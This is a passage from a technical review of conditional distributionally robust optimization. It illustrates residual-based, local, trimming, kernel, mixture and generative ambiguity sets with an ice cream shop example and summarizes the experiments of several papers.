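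Another approach uses covariates whose distribution in the target population is known as a benchmark. Each covariate is treated as the outcome to see how far its distribution shifts given the others. For example, if 40% of survey respondents of a certain age and income have a degree, compared with 30% in the population, the ratio of population share to survey share is 0.75 for people with a degree and about 1.17 for those without. Γ would then have to be at least 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using the largest such value, or a high quantile, as the Γ for the real outcome. The calculation is easy to defend, but it assumes that outcomes shift no more than covariates do, which could be false if, for example, an illness stops people from answering.

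Outcomes from the new population can show that a bound is too small. If a follow-up study found that 25% of adults in that context had anxiety, any Γ below 1.75 would be wrong. Confirming a bound is harder, because other contexts may have shifted further.

In sensitivity analysis, one can avoid choosing Γ by reporting the value at which the conclusion changes, such as 1.75 in the drug example. Readers then only have to judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. This is less helpful for a prediction model, which has no single conclusion to overturn, but one can still check how much its predictions change with Γ. In the simulation with 16 covariates, any Γ from 4 to 16 gave similar results.

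These replies support using the method to make predictions, because ordinary training also relies on an untested bound. Ordinary training corresponds to Γ = 1, which assumes that respondents and non-respondents with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes. That assumption is hard to believe for an online survey that at most one person in ten answers. The replies do not make the certificate more credible, because it is still only as credible as the bound it assumes.

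## Reference distributions when each context is seen once

Ratio and KL bounds limit how far probabilities can move from a reference distribution, so each context needs its own reference. If contexts repeat, it can be estimated by counting outcomes. But when the covariate is continuous, such as an exact temperature, no two days share a context, and the records contain at most one outcome for each. If one day was recorded at 22.31 degrees, the empirical distribution of demand at that temperature puts probability 1 on that day's demand. A KL ball of any finite radius around this distribution contains only the distribution itself, because every distribution in the ball must give zero probability to outcomes that have zero probability under the reference.

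A Wasserstein ball centred on one day's demand contains other distributions, but that demand is noisy, so the radius would have to cover the whole spread of demand. The usual remedy is to also use outcomes from other contexts. This requires an assumption about how the contexts are related, and the reference distribution is biased if the assumption is wrong.

### Adding residuals to a prediction

*Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* assumes that Y = f\*(X) + ε, where f\* is the true conditional mean and the error ε has the same distribution in every context. A regression gives an estimate f̂, and each of the n records gives a residual, the outcome minus its fitted value. Adding every residual to the prediction at x gives n equally likely scenarios:

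$$\hat f(x)+y_i-\hat f(x_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

These scenarios form the reference distribution at x, even if no record comes from that context.

Suppose the ice cream shop now uses the forecast temperature and has five days on record. Tomorrow's forecast is 21 degrees. The least-squares line is 40 + 4(x − 20), where x is the forecast temperature, so predicted demand is 44 crates.

| Temperature | Demand | Fitted value | Residual | Scenario at 21 degrees |
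|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 | 24 | 2 | 46 |
| 18 | 28 | 32 | −4 | 40 |
| 20 | 39 | 40 | −1 | 43 |
| 22 | 54 | 48 | 6 | 50 |
| 24 | 53 | 56 | −3 | 41 |

The shop needs the smallest order that covers demand with probability at least 3/4. That is 46 crates, which covers four of the five scenarios and has an expected loss of £5.20.

The paper considers three kinds of ambiguity set around these scenarios, and they have different effects on the order:

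- A Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 2 adds 2 × £3 = £6 to the worst-case risk of every order, if demand has no upper limit. The bound rises to £11.20, but the best order is still 46.
- A second set lets each scenario move by at most 2 crates. The best order is then 47, with a worst-case risk of £8.20.
- A third keeps the scenarios and changes their probabilities. If no scenario may have a probability above 1/2, the worst-case risk is the mean of the two largest losses. The best whole number of crates is 48, with a worst-case risk of £7.50.

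The third set excludes demand above 50 crates, the highest scenario, although five days are unlikely to include the busiest possible one. Its computational advantage is that, for many ways of limiting the probabilities, it leads to a convex problem whenever the original problem is convex. The other two sets also lead to tractable problems for simple losses such as the shop's, but these problems generally become NP-hard when the decision-maker can make further decisions after seeing the outcome.

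### What the radius must cover

A Wasserstein radius at x has to allow for three errors. With the true f\*, scenario i would have been f\*(x) + εᵢ. The actual scenario differs from it by the regression's error at x minus its error at xᵢ. Moving each scenario to its correct value is one way to transport the reference distribution, so the triangle inequality gives

$$W_1\big(\hat P(\cdot|x),P(\cdot|x)\big)\le|\hat f(x)-f^*(x)|+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+W_1\big(P^*_n(\cdot|x),P(\cdot|x)\big).$$

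Here P\*ₙ is the distribution on the n corrected scenarios. Its distance from the true distribution is the sampling error that would remain if the regression were perfect.

The first error depends on the context. With five days of data, the standard error of the fitted line is about 2.2 crates at 21 degrees but 7.7 at 30, so a radius that suits a mild day is too small for a hot one.

The last error shrinks slowly when outcomes have many components. With ten asset returns, the general bound falls as n to the power −1/10, so halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. Under stronger conditions, a much smaller radius, shrinking as 1/√n, gives similar guarantees. The formulas contain unknown constants, and the paper recommends cross-validation instead.

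Bias enters through both the fitted curve and the residuals. If the regression is misspecified, every scenario at x is off by the same amount, however many records there are. The residuals then include the curve's errors at other temperatures as well as noise, which tends to widen the reference distribution but does not correct its centre. If demand varies more on hot days than on cool ones, residuals from cool days also understate the risk on a hot day. A later extension by the same researchers lets the scale of the errors depend on the covariates.

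Residuals are also too small when the sample is small, because the line is fitted to the same points. One correction is to compute each residual from a line fitted without that day. For the shop, this changes the residuals to about 5, −5.7, −1.3, 8.6 and −7.5 and raises the order from 46 to 49. With so few days, this correction matters more than using a radius of 2.

### Simulated portfolios with a misspecified regression

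The main test of the residual method is a simulated portfolio of ten assets. The investor minimises the expected loss plus ten times the mean of the worst fifth of losses. Any loss in the worst fifth therefore has a weight of 1 + 10/0.2 = 51. If returns are unbounded and their distance is the sum of the changes in the ten returns, the Wasserstein ball adds 51 times the radius times the largest share of money in any one asset to the objective. Unlike in the shop's problem, a larger radius changes the decision here, because it favours more evenly spread portfolios.

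Returns depend on three covariates raised to the power 0.5, 1 or 2, while the fitted model is always linear, so it is misspecified unless the power is 1. The model is fitted to 3, 10 or 100 covariates, most of them irrelevant when there are 10 or 100. With ordinary least squares, sample sizes run from 20 to 200 for 3 covariates and from 505 to 5,050 for 100. For each setting, the researchers drew 50 datasets and 20 contexts, and used 20,000 draws from the true conditional distribution to estimate how far each portfolio was from the best one. The baseline used the same residual scenarios without an ambiguity set.

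They chose the radius by cross-validation in three ways. The first ignores the covariates. The second picks a single radius for the residual method. The third picks a radius for the particular context, using a second regression on the held-out data to generate test outcomes.

The Wasserstein ball beat the baseline in almost every setting, and its advantage shrank as the sample grew. The set that moves each scenario separately did about as well. Changing only the probabilities, within a limit on their Hellinger distance, helped little with 3 covariates and somewhat more with many.

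The exception was the case of squared covariates and large samples, where the single radius chosen for the residual method made the portfolios worse than the baseline, while the context-specific radius still helped. One possible reason is that the rule for choosing the single radius scores a portfolio chosen for one context against all the held-out returns, most of which come from other contexts. Portfolios that do reasonably well in every context therefore score well, which may make the chosen radius too large. The rule also left the worst-case bound too pessimistic in this case even with 5,050 records, whereas in the other two cases the excess pessimism shrank towards zero.

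These results show that a ball can compensate for a moderately wrong regression when data are scarce. They do not test the assumption about the residuals, because the simulated errors have the same distribution in every context.

### Conditioning a joint ball on a neighbourhood

*Distributionally Robust Local Non-parametric Conditional Estimation* presents a method that needs no regression. Each recorded pair of covariates and outcome can move by a total distance of up to r, split between the covariates and the outcome. The method then finds the decision with the lowest worst-case average loss over the pairs that end up in a neighbourhood of x₀.

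For the shop, let the neighbourhood be all temperatures within 2 degrees of 21, let r = 1, and let a change of one degree count the same as a change of one crate. The days at 20 and 22 degrees cannot leave the neighbourhood. The days at 18 and 24 can reach its edge only by using their whole allowance, and the day at 16 is too far away to reach it.

If the shop orders 54 crates, demand on the 20-degree day can fall from 39 to 38, which leaves 16 crates over and costs £16. Demand on the 22-degree day can rise from 54 to 55, which costs £3. The average is £9.50. The 18-degree day had demand for 28 crates and would cost £26, so including it raises the average to £15. The 24-degree day would cost only £1 and lower the average, so the worst case leaves it out. The general procedure is to find the worst loss for each nearby record, then add the optional records in descending order of loss until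 the average stops rising. The best whole number of crates for the shop is 54.

The worst-case risk is convex in the decision if the loss is, and it depends only on nearby records. The worst loss for each record has a simple formula when the task is to estimate a mean or a quantile of a single outcome.

The size of the neighbourhood matters as much as the radius r. If the neighbourhood is the single point x₀ and r is positive, no record has to stay in it, so the worst case can consist of the worst nearby outcome. With squared error, the best estimate is then roughly halfway between the smallest and largest nearby outcomes. If outcomes have no upper limit, this estimate grows without bound as data accumulate, even if the true mean is finite. If r is zero and the neighbourhood reaches to the k-th nearest record, the method is ordinary k-nearest-neighbour regression. Its estimate converges to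 the true mean if the mean is continuous in the covariates and k grows but more slowly than the sample size.

The local method is biased because its neighbourhood includes contexts other than x₀. It keeps the 22-degree day's demand at 54 crates, whereas the residual method lowered it to 50 to allow for the cooler forecast. Errors from days warmer and cooler than 21 degrees may cancel, but not if most of the records are on one side. The guarantee applies to the expected loss over the whole neighbourhood, not at x₀ itself.

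### Tests of the local estimator

One experiment uses this kind of imbalance. The covariate lies between 0 and 1, and its density falls by 70% at 0.3. The outcome is sin(10x) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The researchers drew 500 samples of 100 records and used each to estimate the mean outcome at 21 points between 0.2 and 0.4. The baselines were k-nearest neighbours, two kernel averages that weight records by closeness, and an earlier robust version of k-nearest neighbours that allows outcomes to move but not covariates. The local robust estimator had a lower average error than both nearest-neighbour methods at every point, and the lowest of all near 0.3. Further from 0.3, the Nadaraya–Watson kernel average was slightly better.

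The other experiment estimates the value of a handwritten digit from the MNIST image collection, treating the label as a number. The table gives the percentage of estimates that round to the correct digit, averaged over 100 runs with 100 test images each.

| Method | 50 training images | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 24 | 35 | 60 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | 30 | 38 | 65 |
| Epanechnikov kernel | 26 | 32 | 50 |
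| Earlier robust nearest neighbours | 29 | 41 | 67 |
| Local robust estimator | 36 | 46 | 71 |

The robust estimator is clearly more often exactly right than Nadaraya–Watson, but its mistakes are sometimes larger. Although it minimises worst-case squared error, its root mean squared error with 500 training images was 1.41, slightly higher than Nadaraya–Watson's 1.32.

### A minimum probability for the neighbourhood

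Nguyen and colleagues extend the local method to portfolios, using a ball that limits the average distance moved instead of the distance for each record. The worst-case distribution could then leave only a millionth of the total probability in the neighbourhood and move its outcomes very far, because moving so little probability adds almost nothing to the average distance. The conditional expectation would depend only on those extreme outcomes.

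They therefore consider only joint distributions that give the neighbourhood a probability of at least ε. With a ball of order 1 and radius r, the probability mass that ends up in the neighbourhood can have moved an average distance of at most r/ε, which is 10 if r = 1 and ε = 0.1. The minimum probability matters most when the neighbourhood is a single context, because records can leave a single point by moving only a tiny distance.

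For portfolios that trade off mean return against variance or conditional value-at-risk, the problem becomes a convex conic program that standard solvers can handle. Nguyen and colleagues see two advantages over the residual method: prediction and investment form one problem, and the manager can condition on a range of market conditions instead of an exact value. In experiments on the US stock market, they report a higher Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) than the benchmarks. The lower and upper quantiles of return also compared well. These results come from real returns but only one market history, and a good Sharpe ratio does not show that the ambiguity set contained the true conditional distribution.

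### Trimming the data

Esteban-Pérez and Morales (2020), in *Distributionally robust stochastic programs with side information based on trimmings*, start from the fact that conditioning on a neighbourhood with probability α removes all the probability outside it and multiplies the rest by 1/α. The true conditional distribution is therefore a trimming of the true joint distribution, meaning a distribution in which no event is more than 1/α times as likely as under the joint distribution. The same 1/α limit defines the mean of the worst share α of losses.

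Their ambiguity set contains every distribution on the neighbourhood that lies within a transport distance r of some trimming of the data. The method is also called partial transport, because only part of the data has to move. For a single context, α is zero, so the method needs a positive substitute. If K/N is used, where N is the number of records, the trimming with the smallest transport distance to the neighbourhood consists of the K nearest neighbours.

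Suppose the shop conditions on exactly 21 degrees and takes α = 2/5, so no day can have a weight above 1/2. The trimming that requires the least movement gives weight 1/2 to each of the days at 20 and 22 degrees, and moving them to 21 takes a transport distance of 1. A radius of 1 therefore allows no other changes. Demand is 39 or 54 with equal probability, and the best order is 54.

With a radius of 2, the worst-case distribution can include the 18-degree day in place of one of these days, which adds 1/2 × (3 − 1) = 1 to the distance. An order of 54 then has a worst-case risk of £20.50, the average of £15 from the 20-degree day and £26 from the 18-degree day. The best whole number of crates falls to 50, with a worst-case risk of £17.

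The problem is as easy to solve as an ordinary Wasserstein problem without covariates. Esteban-Pérez and Morales also prove a finite-sample guarantee and convergence to the best decision. They test the method on a newsvendor problem and a portfolio problem against three alternatives: plain nearest neighbours, the earlier robust version, and a Wasserstein ball around the nearest neighbours. All three alternatives choose the relevant records before considering the worst case, whereas the trimming method treats that choice as uncertain, as the 18-degree day illustrates.

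Trimming can also deal with contaminated data. If at least a share α of the records is sound, some trimming discards all the bad ones, though the worst case also covers trimmings that keep bad records. Trimming uses outcomes from other contexts without adjusting them, so the bias for a single context is much the same as with a neighbourhood. A larger α brings in outcomes from more distant contexts, while a smaller α relies on fewer records and makes the reference noisier.

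### A kernel set that widens away from the data

Now suppose the forecast is 35 degrees, hotter than any day on record. The fitted line predicts demand for 100 crates, but demand on the two days closest in temperature was only 54 and 53. Neither the line nor those two days can give us much confidence about demand at 35 degrees. In *Distributionally Robust Decision Making Leveraging Conditional Distributions*, Chen, Kim and Anderson (2022) propose a set of distributions that grows as the context gets further from the data.

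A kernel is a measure of similarity. The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Given a kernel l on outcomes, one can represent a distribution Q by the function

$$\mu_Q(y)=\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q}\,l(Y,y),$$

the average similarity between y and an outcome drawn from Q. The distance between two distributions is the distance between their functions, in a space of functions that the kernel defines. Two single-point distributions have a finite distance, so the KL problem does not arise.

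The method estimates the function for P(Y|X=x) as a weighted sum over the recorded outcomes, with more weight on records from similar contexts. To measure how well the data cover x, it adds a fictitious record at x with an unknown outcome and computes the weight β it would receive. For a Gaussian kernel, the radius is

$$|\beta|+C(N+1)^{-1/4},$$

where C is a constant that the user must choose.

If m records lie exactly at x and all others are so far away that their similarity to x is zero, then β = 1/(m + 1 + c), where c > 0 comes from a penalty that prevents overfitting. When c is close to zero, nine records at x give a β of about 0.1. With no records at x, β is about 1 and the set contains every distribution, as it should.

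With a larger penalty, the set can be wrong where caution matters most, when no records are near x. In that case, the recorded outcomes receive no weight and the centre is the zero function, but with c = 1, β is only 1/2. Any function that represents a single outcome as certain is at distance 1 from zero. If the second term of the radius is below 1/2, the set therefore excludes all such functions, although the data rule out none of those outcomes. The convergence rate that Chen and colleagues use also requires c to grow with the sample size.

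The guarantee also has a gap. The paper acknowledges that the second term of the radius comes from a result about the average error over contexts, but applies it to the particular context x, where the error may be much larger.

The dual problem is to find a smooth function that lies above the loss at every outcome, while minimising the function's estimated mean plus the radius times a measure of its roughness. In practice, Chen and colleagues check this upper bound at only finitely many outcomes, so the computed worst case can be too low.

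That list also keeps the problem finite. The Gaussian kernel distance between two certain outcomes never exceeds √2, so moving demand to 8,000 crates costs hardly more than moving it to 200. A linear loss would have no finite worst case if demand were unlimited. For the same reason, the kernel ball contains the Wasserstein ball of a corresponding radius. (The paper states the inclusion the other way round, but its proof establishes this one.)

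The researchers tested the method by scheduling power generation on an 11-node model of the Texas grid. The 18 covariates are the time of day, the time of year, and the temperature and rainfall in eight regions. For 60 sampled hours, the researchers compared the robust schedule with one based on average demand, one based on a kernel forecast, and the best schedule with perfect foresight. The kernel-based schedule cost almost as little as the one with perfect foresight. The robust schedule cost slightly more, but its cost rose much less in the worst of several trials with random noise added to demand. A radius that varied with the context also gave a lower worst-case cost than fixed radii of 0.15 and 3. These trials test sensitivity to noise around the actual demand, so they provide little evidence about protection when the conditional distribution itself is wrong.

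### A union of balls

The common framework of *Conditional Risk Minimization with Side Information* replaces the single ball with a union of many balls, each with its own weights on the recorded outcomes and its own radius:

$$\bigcup_{(p,\delta)\in\mathcal V}\Big\{Q:\ W\Big(Q,\ \sum_i p_i\,\delta_{y_i}\Big)\le\delta\Big\}.$$

In this formula, δ with a subscript denotes a point mass at a recorded outcome, and δ alone denotes the radius. The set 𝓥 contains the permitted combinations of weights and radius.

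The trimming example has this form. With a total budget of 2, equal weights on the 20- and 22-degree days use 1 to move the temperatures and leave a radius of 1 for demand. Replacing the 20-degree day with the 18-degree day uses the whole budget and leaves a radius of zero. The joint ball of Nguyen and colleagues leads to a similar trade-off. A method that fixes the weights in advance, such as a ball around the nearest neighbours, has only one pair in 𝓥, so it does not protect against choosing the wrong neighbours.

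Every member of the union belongs to an ordinary ball, so the worst-case risk is the largest of the ordinary worst-case risks over 𝓥. The paper derives its convex problems from this property. It describes the earlier formulas for mean–variance and mean–conditional value-at-risk portfolios as conservative approximations and replaces them with exact ones. It also covers rank-dependent expected utility, which models people who give extra weight to extreme outcomes. In portfolio experiments with this criterion, the conditional models converged to the best portfolio, while models that ignored the covariates did not.

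The union makes the assumptions easier to compare, but someone still has to choose 𝓥. For the shop, this means deciding how many crates of error a degree of temperature should count for. One crate per degree is too little if demand changes steeply around 21 degrees, and five days of records are too few to show whether it does.

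## Worst cases drawn from several sources or a generative model

A ball contains every distribution close enough to its reference, including some that no plausible process would produce. Researchers have therefore restricted the worst case in other ways, such as requiring it to reproduce averages in the training data, mix distributions from several datasets, or come from a chosen family of generative models. These restrictions remove needless caution when they are correct, but an incorrect restriction excludes the true distribution, and a larger radius may still not include it.

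### Matching averages in the training data

One such method, from 2014, uses no reference distribution at all. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, extend it from log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, to other losses. They assume covariate shift, so contexts that were rare in training may be common when the model is in use. The user picks features φ(x,y) of the context and outcome, and the predictor P̂ solves

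$$\min_{\hat P}\ \max_{Q\in\Xi}\ \mathbb E_{X\sim P_{\text{new}}}\,\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q(\cdot|X)}\big[-\log\hat P(Y|X)\big].$$

The set Ξ contains every conditional distribution that gives the features the same averages over the training contexts as the training records do.

Suppose the ice cream shop's only feature is whether demand is high. With sun on 60% of training days, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The set contains the true probabilities, 0.9 in sun and 0.2 in rain, but also pairs such as 0.5 in sun and 0.8 in rain, which have the same average. For a dry summer with sun on 90% of days, the best predictions against this set are about 0.54 in sun and 0.74 in rain. Their expected log loss is 0.68 for every distribution in the set, hardly better than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5. With a separate feature for each forecast, only the true pair would remain. The choice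 of features therefore controls the size of the set, as a radius does in other methods.

In general, the solution is

$$\hat P(y|x)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{new}}(x)}\ \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\Big),$$

where the multipliers θ make the averages match. If the features would give odds of 9 to 1 in a context equally common in both settings, the odds fall to about 1.25 to 1 in a context ten times as common in the new setting. The predictor is therefore close to uniform where training data are thin.

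That can be too cautious. Liu and Ziebart trained classifiers to sort documents into six categories, then tested them with one of the two training languages replaced by another. Logistic regression had a log loss between 6.5 and 12.7. The robust predictor's loss was between 2.4 and 2.5, only slightly better than the 2.6 or so that a uniform guess would score if the figures are in bits, as they appear to be. A version that lets the user specify which features carry over to the new setting brought the loss below 2. If every feature carries over fully, the method reduces to reweighting the training records.

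None of this protects against concept shift. If the probability of high demand in rain rises to 0.6, as in August, the average weighted by the old forecast frequencies becomes 0.78 instead of 0.62, and the new distribution lies outside the set.

### Mixtures of several sources

Records from several places give some evidence of how P(Y|X) varies. Suppose a company sells ice cream in towns A and B and plans to open in a third. Sun and rain forecasts are equally common there, but nobody has recorded any sales.

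| Forecast | Probability of high demand, town A | Town B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, treat the new town's conditional distribution as an unknown mixture of those in the L source datasets. Cross-entropy is another name for log loss. With the covariate distribution fixed at the new town's Q(X), the classifier's parameters θ solve

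$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\gamma}\ \sum_{l=1}^{L}\gamma_l\ \mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\,\mathbb E_{Y\sim P^{(l)}(\cdot|X)}\,\ell(X,Y,\theta),$$

where the weights γ are non-negative and add up to 1.

For a fixed classifier, the worst mixture is the source with the highest expected loss, but the best classifier usually has to balance several sources. In the example, the best classifier predicts the probabilities given by an equal mixture of A and B, 0.75 in sun and 0.25 in rain. Its expected log loss is 0.56 whether the new town resembles A or B. If the company instead pooled its records, with 90% from A and the same mix of forecasts in each town, it would predict 0.87 and 0.37, and its expected log loss would be 0.71 if the new town resembled B.

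The weights are the same in every context, so the set is not rectangular. In every mixture of A and B, high demand is exactly 50 percentage points more likely in sun than in rain. If the new town's probabilities of high demand are 0.6 in sun and 0.4 in rain, it lies outside the set, although each figure occurs in one of the sources. The log loss is then 0.73, above the set's worst case of 0.56. Even a blend of the two towns' customers can lie outside the set if the mix varies with the weather. The set has no radius to enlarge, so the company would have to add sources or let the weights vary by context.

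In 2015, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a version for linear regression, which has a closed-form solution under squared error. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) adds a radius for uncertainty about the new covariate distribution, which matters when there are few records from the new setting.

The better-known Group DRO mixes the joint distributions of the sources and needs no data from the new setting. Its set of distributions is the same as the conditional set when every source has the new town's mix of forecasts. In a numerical example with covariate shift, Guo, Wang and colleagues report a lower worst-case risk for the conditional method than for Group DRO or pooled training. They measured that risk over the conditional set, and only their own method minimises the worst-case risk over that set.

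### Estimating the worst mixture

With two classes and a linear model, the log loss is log(1 + exp(θᵀX)) − YθᵀX. Only the second term depends on the source, so the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\gamma\ \Big\{\sum_l\gamma_l\,\theta^{\mathsf T}\mu^{(l)}+S(\theta)\Big\},\qquad \mu^{(l)}=-\mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\big[P^{(l)}(Y=1|X)\,X\big].$$

S(θ) is the average of log(1 + exp(θᵀX)) over the new covariates, so it can be computed without outcomes. The vectors μ⁽ˡ⁾ are harder to estimate, because they combine contexts from the new town with the outcomes those contexts would have in source l, and no record contains both.

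An obvious estimate fits a classifier f̂ to source l and applies it to the N new contexts, but any error in f̂ then goes straight into μ⁽ˡ⁾. The remedy is to measure that error on the source's own n records, reweighted to resemble the new town:

$$\hat\mu^{(l)}=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(X^{\text{new}}_j)\,X^{\text{new}}_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\omega(X_i)\big(Y_i-\hat f(X_i)\big)X_i,$$

where ω̂ estimates the ratio of new to old frequencies, Q(X)/P⁽ˡ⁾(X). If f̂ predicts 0.8 on town A's sunny days when the true probability is 0.9, the residuals there average 0.1, and the second term restores the difference. As with the policy method described earlier, the errors of the two estimates multiply, so both can converge fairly slowly. The correction cannot help in contexts that never occur in the source.

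The researchers then solve the minimax problem with an algorithm called Mirror Prox. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Move θ a little in the direction that lowers the objective and γ in the direction that raises it, keeping the weights non-negative and their sum at 1.
2. Compute the gradients at this trial point, return to the starting point, and take the actual step with the new gradients.

Plain alternating steps tend to circle the solution, and looking one step ahead reduces the oscillation.

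The estimated coefficients approach those of the ideal robust classifier at a rate of √(d/n), where d is the number of covariates. This was hard to prove because many mixtures can be almost equally bad, and a direct argument gives only a rate of (d/n)^(1/4). The √(d/n) rate requires sources that differ from one another and many more unlabelled records from the new setting than labelled records from the sources.

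### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

If the worst-case weights were known, the estimate of a single coefficient would be approximately normal in large samples, and the usual confidence interval would work. But the weights are also estimated, and in two situations the errors in them can make that interval unreliable.

Because a weight cannot be negative, a source whose true weight is at or near zero gets an estimated weight of exactly zero in many samples and a positive one in the rest. This makes the distribution of the estimated coefficient lopsided and the estimate biased. A second problem arises when two sources are nearly alike. Almost any mixture of them is then equally bad, so the estimated weight can swing between 0 and 1 from sample to sample. Guo, Wang and colleagues found both patterns in simulations with two sources of 400 records each and 20 covariates. The bootstrap, which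 resamples the data, fails in the same situations.

Their replacement tries many plausible weights:

1. Draw 500 or 1,000 alternative values of the vectors μ⁽ˡ⁾ from a normal distribution around their estimates, and discard the extreme draws.
2. For each remaining draw, find the worst-case weights.
3. With those weights and the original estimates of μ⁽ˡ⁾, refit the classifier and compute an ordinary interval for the coefficient.
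4. Take the union of all these intervals.

With enough draws, at least one set of weights should be very close to the true one. The interval for that set then has the right coverage, and the union contains it. The union's length still shrinks as 1/√n. In simulations, the union kept 95% coverage in cases where the normal and bootstrap intervals fell below it, and was about as long as an interval based on the true bias, which an analyst would not know in practice.

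The case for using 500 draws rests on the simulations rather than the theory. For two classes, the theoretical error in the nearest weights falls as the number of draws to the power −1/(dL). With 20 covariates (d) and two sources (L), halving the error would take 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as many draws. The interval covers only the coefficient of the robust classifier, and it would be just as narrow if the new town lay outside every mixture.

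### Worst cases from a generative model

A conditional generative model takes a context and produces random outcomes, such as tomorrow's demand for 20 products or the paths of several pedestrians. One can sample from it and put a Wasserstein ball around the samples, but the ball can include distributions with outcomes the model has never produced. For example, if the ice cream shop's model always predicts one box of cones per crate of ice cream, the ball still includes distributions in which demand for ice cream rises and demand for cones falls.

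Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, restrict the worst case to a chosen family of generators Q_ψ with parameters ψ. For a context x and a decision z, they solve

$$\min_z\ \sup_\psi\Big\{\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q_\psi(\cdot|x)}\,\ell(z,Y)\ :\ S_\varepsilon\big(Q_\psi(\cdot|x),\hat P(\cdot|x)\big)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

The reference P̂ is a frozen model, and the method needs only samples from it, so it can be a proprietary system. S_ε is the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of squared Wasserstein distance. It starts from the regularised transport cost

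$$T_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\inf_m\big\{\mathbb E_m\|Y-Y'\|^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(m,P\otimes Q)\big\},$$

where m ranges over the ways of moving P onto Q and P⊗Q pairs their outcomes independently. The KL term favours spread-out transport plans, which makes the cost a smooth function of the samples. Subtracting half of each distribution's cost of transport to itself makes the divergence of any distribution from itself zero:

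$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=T_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12T_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12T_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

The set contains only the distributions in an ordinary Sinkhorn ball that the generator family can produce. A family that keeps one box of cones per crate rules out the implausible combination above. But if customers start to buy tubs instead of cones, the true distribution lies outside the set, however large the radius. It is natural to give the family the same architecture as the frozen model, but the family then has the same limits on what it can represent.

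Earlier generative ambiguity sets instead admit any model whose training loss stays below a limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) does this for diffusion models, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) does it for a broader class of generators. Zhang and colleagues point out that training loss is an average over contexts, so limiting it may not control the distribution in the context where the decision is made. Limiting a radius averaged over contexts has the same weakness.

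### Searching for the worst generator

The algorithm first draws M samples from the frozen model at x and fixes the random inputs of the adjustable generator. It then repeats these steps:

1. Adjust ψ by gradient ascent to raise the average loss minus λ(S_ε − ρ), where λ is the multiplier.
2. Raise λ if the divergence exceeds the radius, and lower it otherwise.
3. After several rounds of the first two steps, move the decision z in the direction that lowers its average loss over the generators found.

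The algorithm returns the average of the decisions it has visited.

If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between outcomes, then for any decision the average loss under a permitted generator differs from that under the frozen model by at most

$$L\sqrt{\rho+\varepsilon\log M}.$$

For the ice cream shop, L is £3 per crate. With ρ = 16 and a negligible ε, the bound is £12, the same as for a Wasserstein radius of 4 crates. The bound limits how pessimistic the worst case can be, but it does not limit the frozen model's error.

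The inner maximisation has no such guarantee. The average loss is generally not concave in the generator network's parameters, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. The computed risk may then be lower than the true worst-case risk, so it does not certify an upper bound.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a convergence result, assuming that each inner step finds the true maximum. Even then, the result leaves a possible gap of 2L√(ρ + ε log M) from the optimum that more iterations do not reduce. The best decision for the frozen model alone is already within this distance of the optimum, because replacing the frozen model with any permitted generator changes a decision's loss by at most half the gap. The theorem therefore does not show that the algorithm improves on ignoring the ambiguity, and evidence of an improvement has to come from experiments.

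### Inventory experiments

In a synthetic experiment, a retailer orders 20 products given five covariates. A missing unit costs between 15 and 25 and a surplus unit between 1 and 3. In about a tenth of contexts, demand has a 10% chance of following a different pattern. The frozen model, trained on 2,000 contexts, is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that turns random numbers and a context into a demand scenario. A second experiment uses M5, a public dataset of retail sales, with demand over the previous ten days as the context.

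| Method | Average cost, frequent contexts | Average cost, rare contexts | Average order, rare contexts | Average cost, M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution known | 423.0 | 514.5 | 28.4 | – |
| Frozen model alone | 436.6 | 537.1 | 26.5 | 1,230 |
| KL ball | 451.4 | 541.1 | 28.3 | 1,459 |
| Wasserstein ball | 436.7 | 532.9 | 27.0 | 1,213 |
| Training-loss budget | 431.2 | 530.4 | 26.8 | 1,712 |
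| Generator family with Sinkhorn radius | 429.6 | 523.5 | 27.3 | 1,203 |

The paper's headline result is a 60% reduction in regret in rare contexts, from 22.6 to 9.0. The average cost in those contexts fell by 2.5%. Regret is a fair measure of avoidable loss, because the cost would be 514.5 even with perfect knowledge of the distribution, but a retailer would see the change as a 2.5% fall in cost. On M5, where the true distribution is unknown, the cost was 2.2% lower than with the frozen model and 0.8% lower than with the Wasserstein ball.

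The frozen model orders too little in rare contexts, so part of the gain comes from ordering more. Ordering more can't explain all of the gain, since the KL ball raised the average order almost to the ideal level and still increased the cost. The extra stock must have gone to the wrong products or contexts. The KL ball also cannot add new demand scenarios, unlike the other sets.

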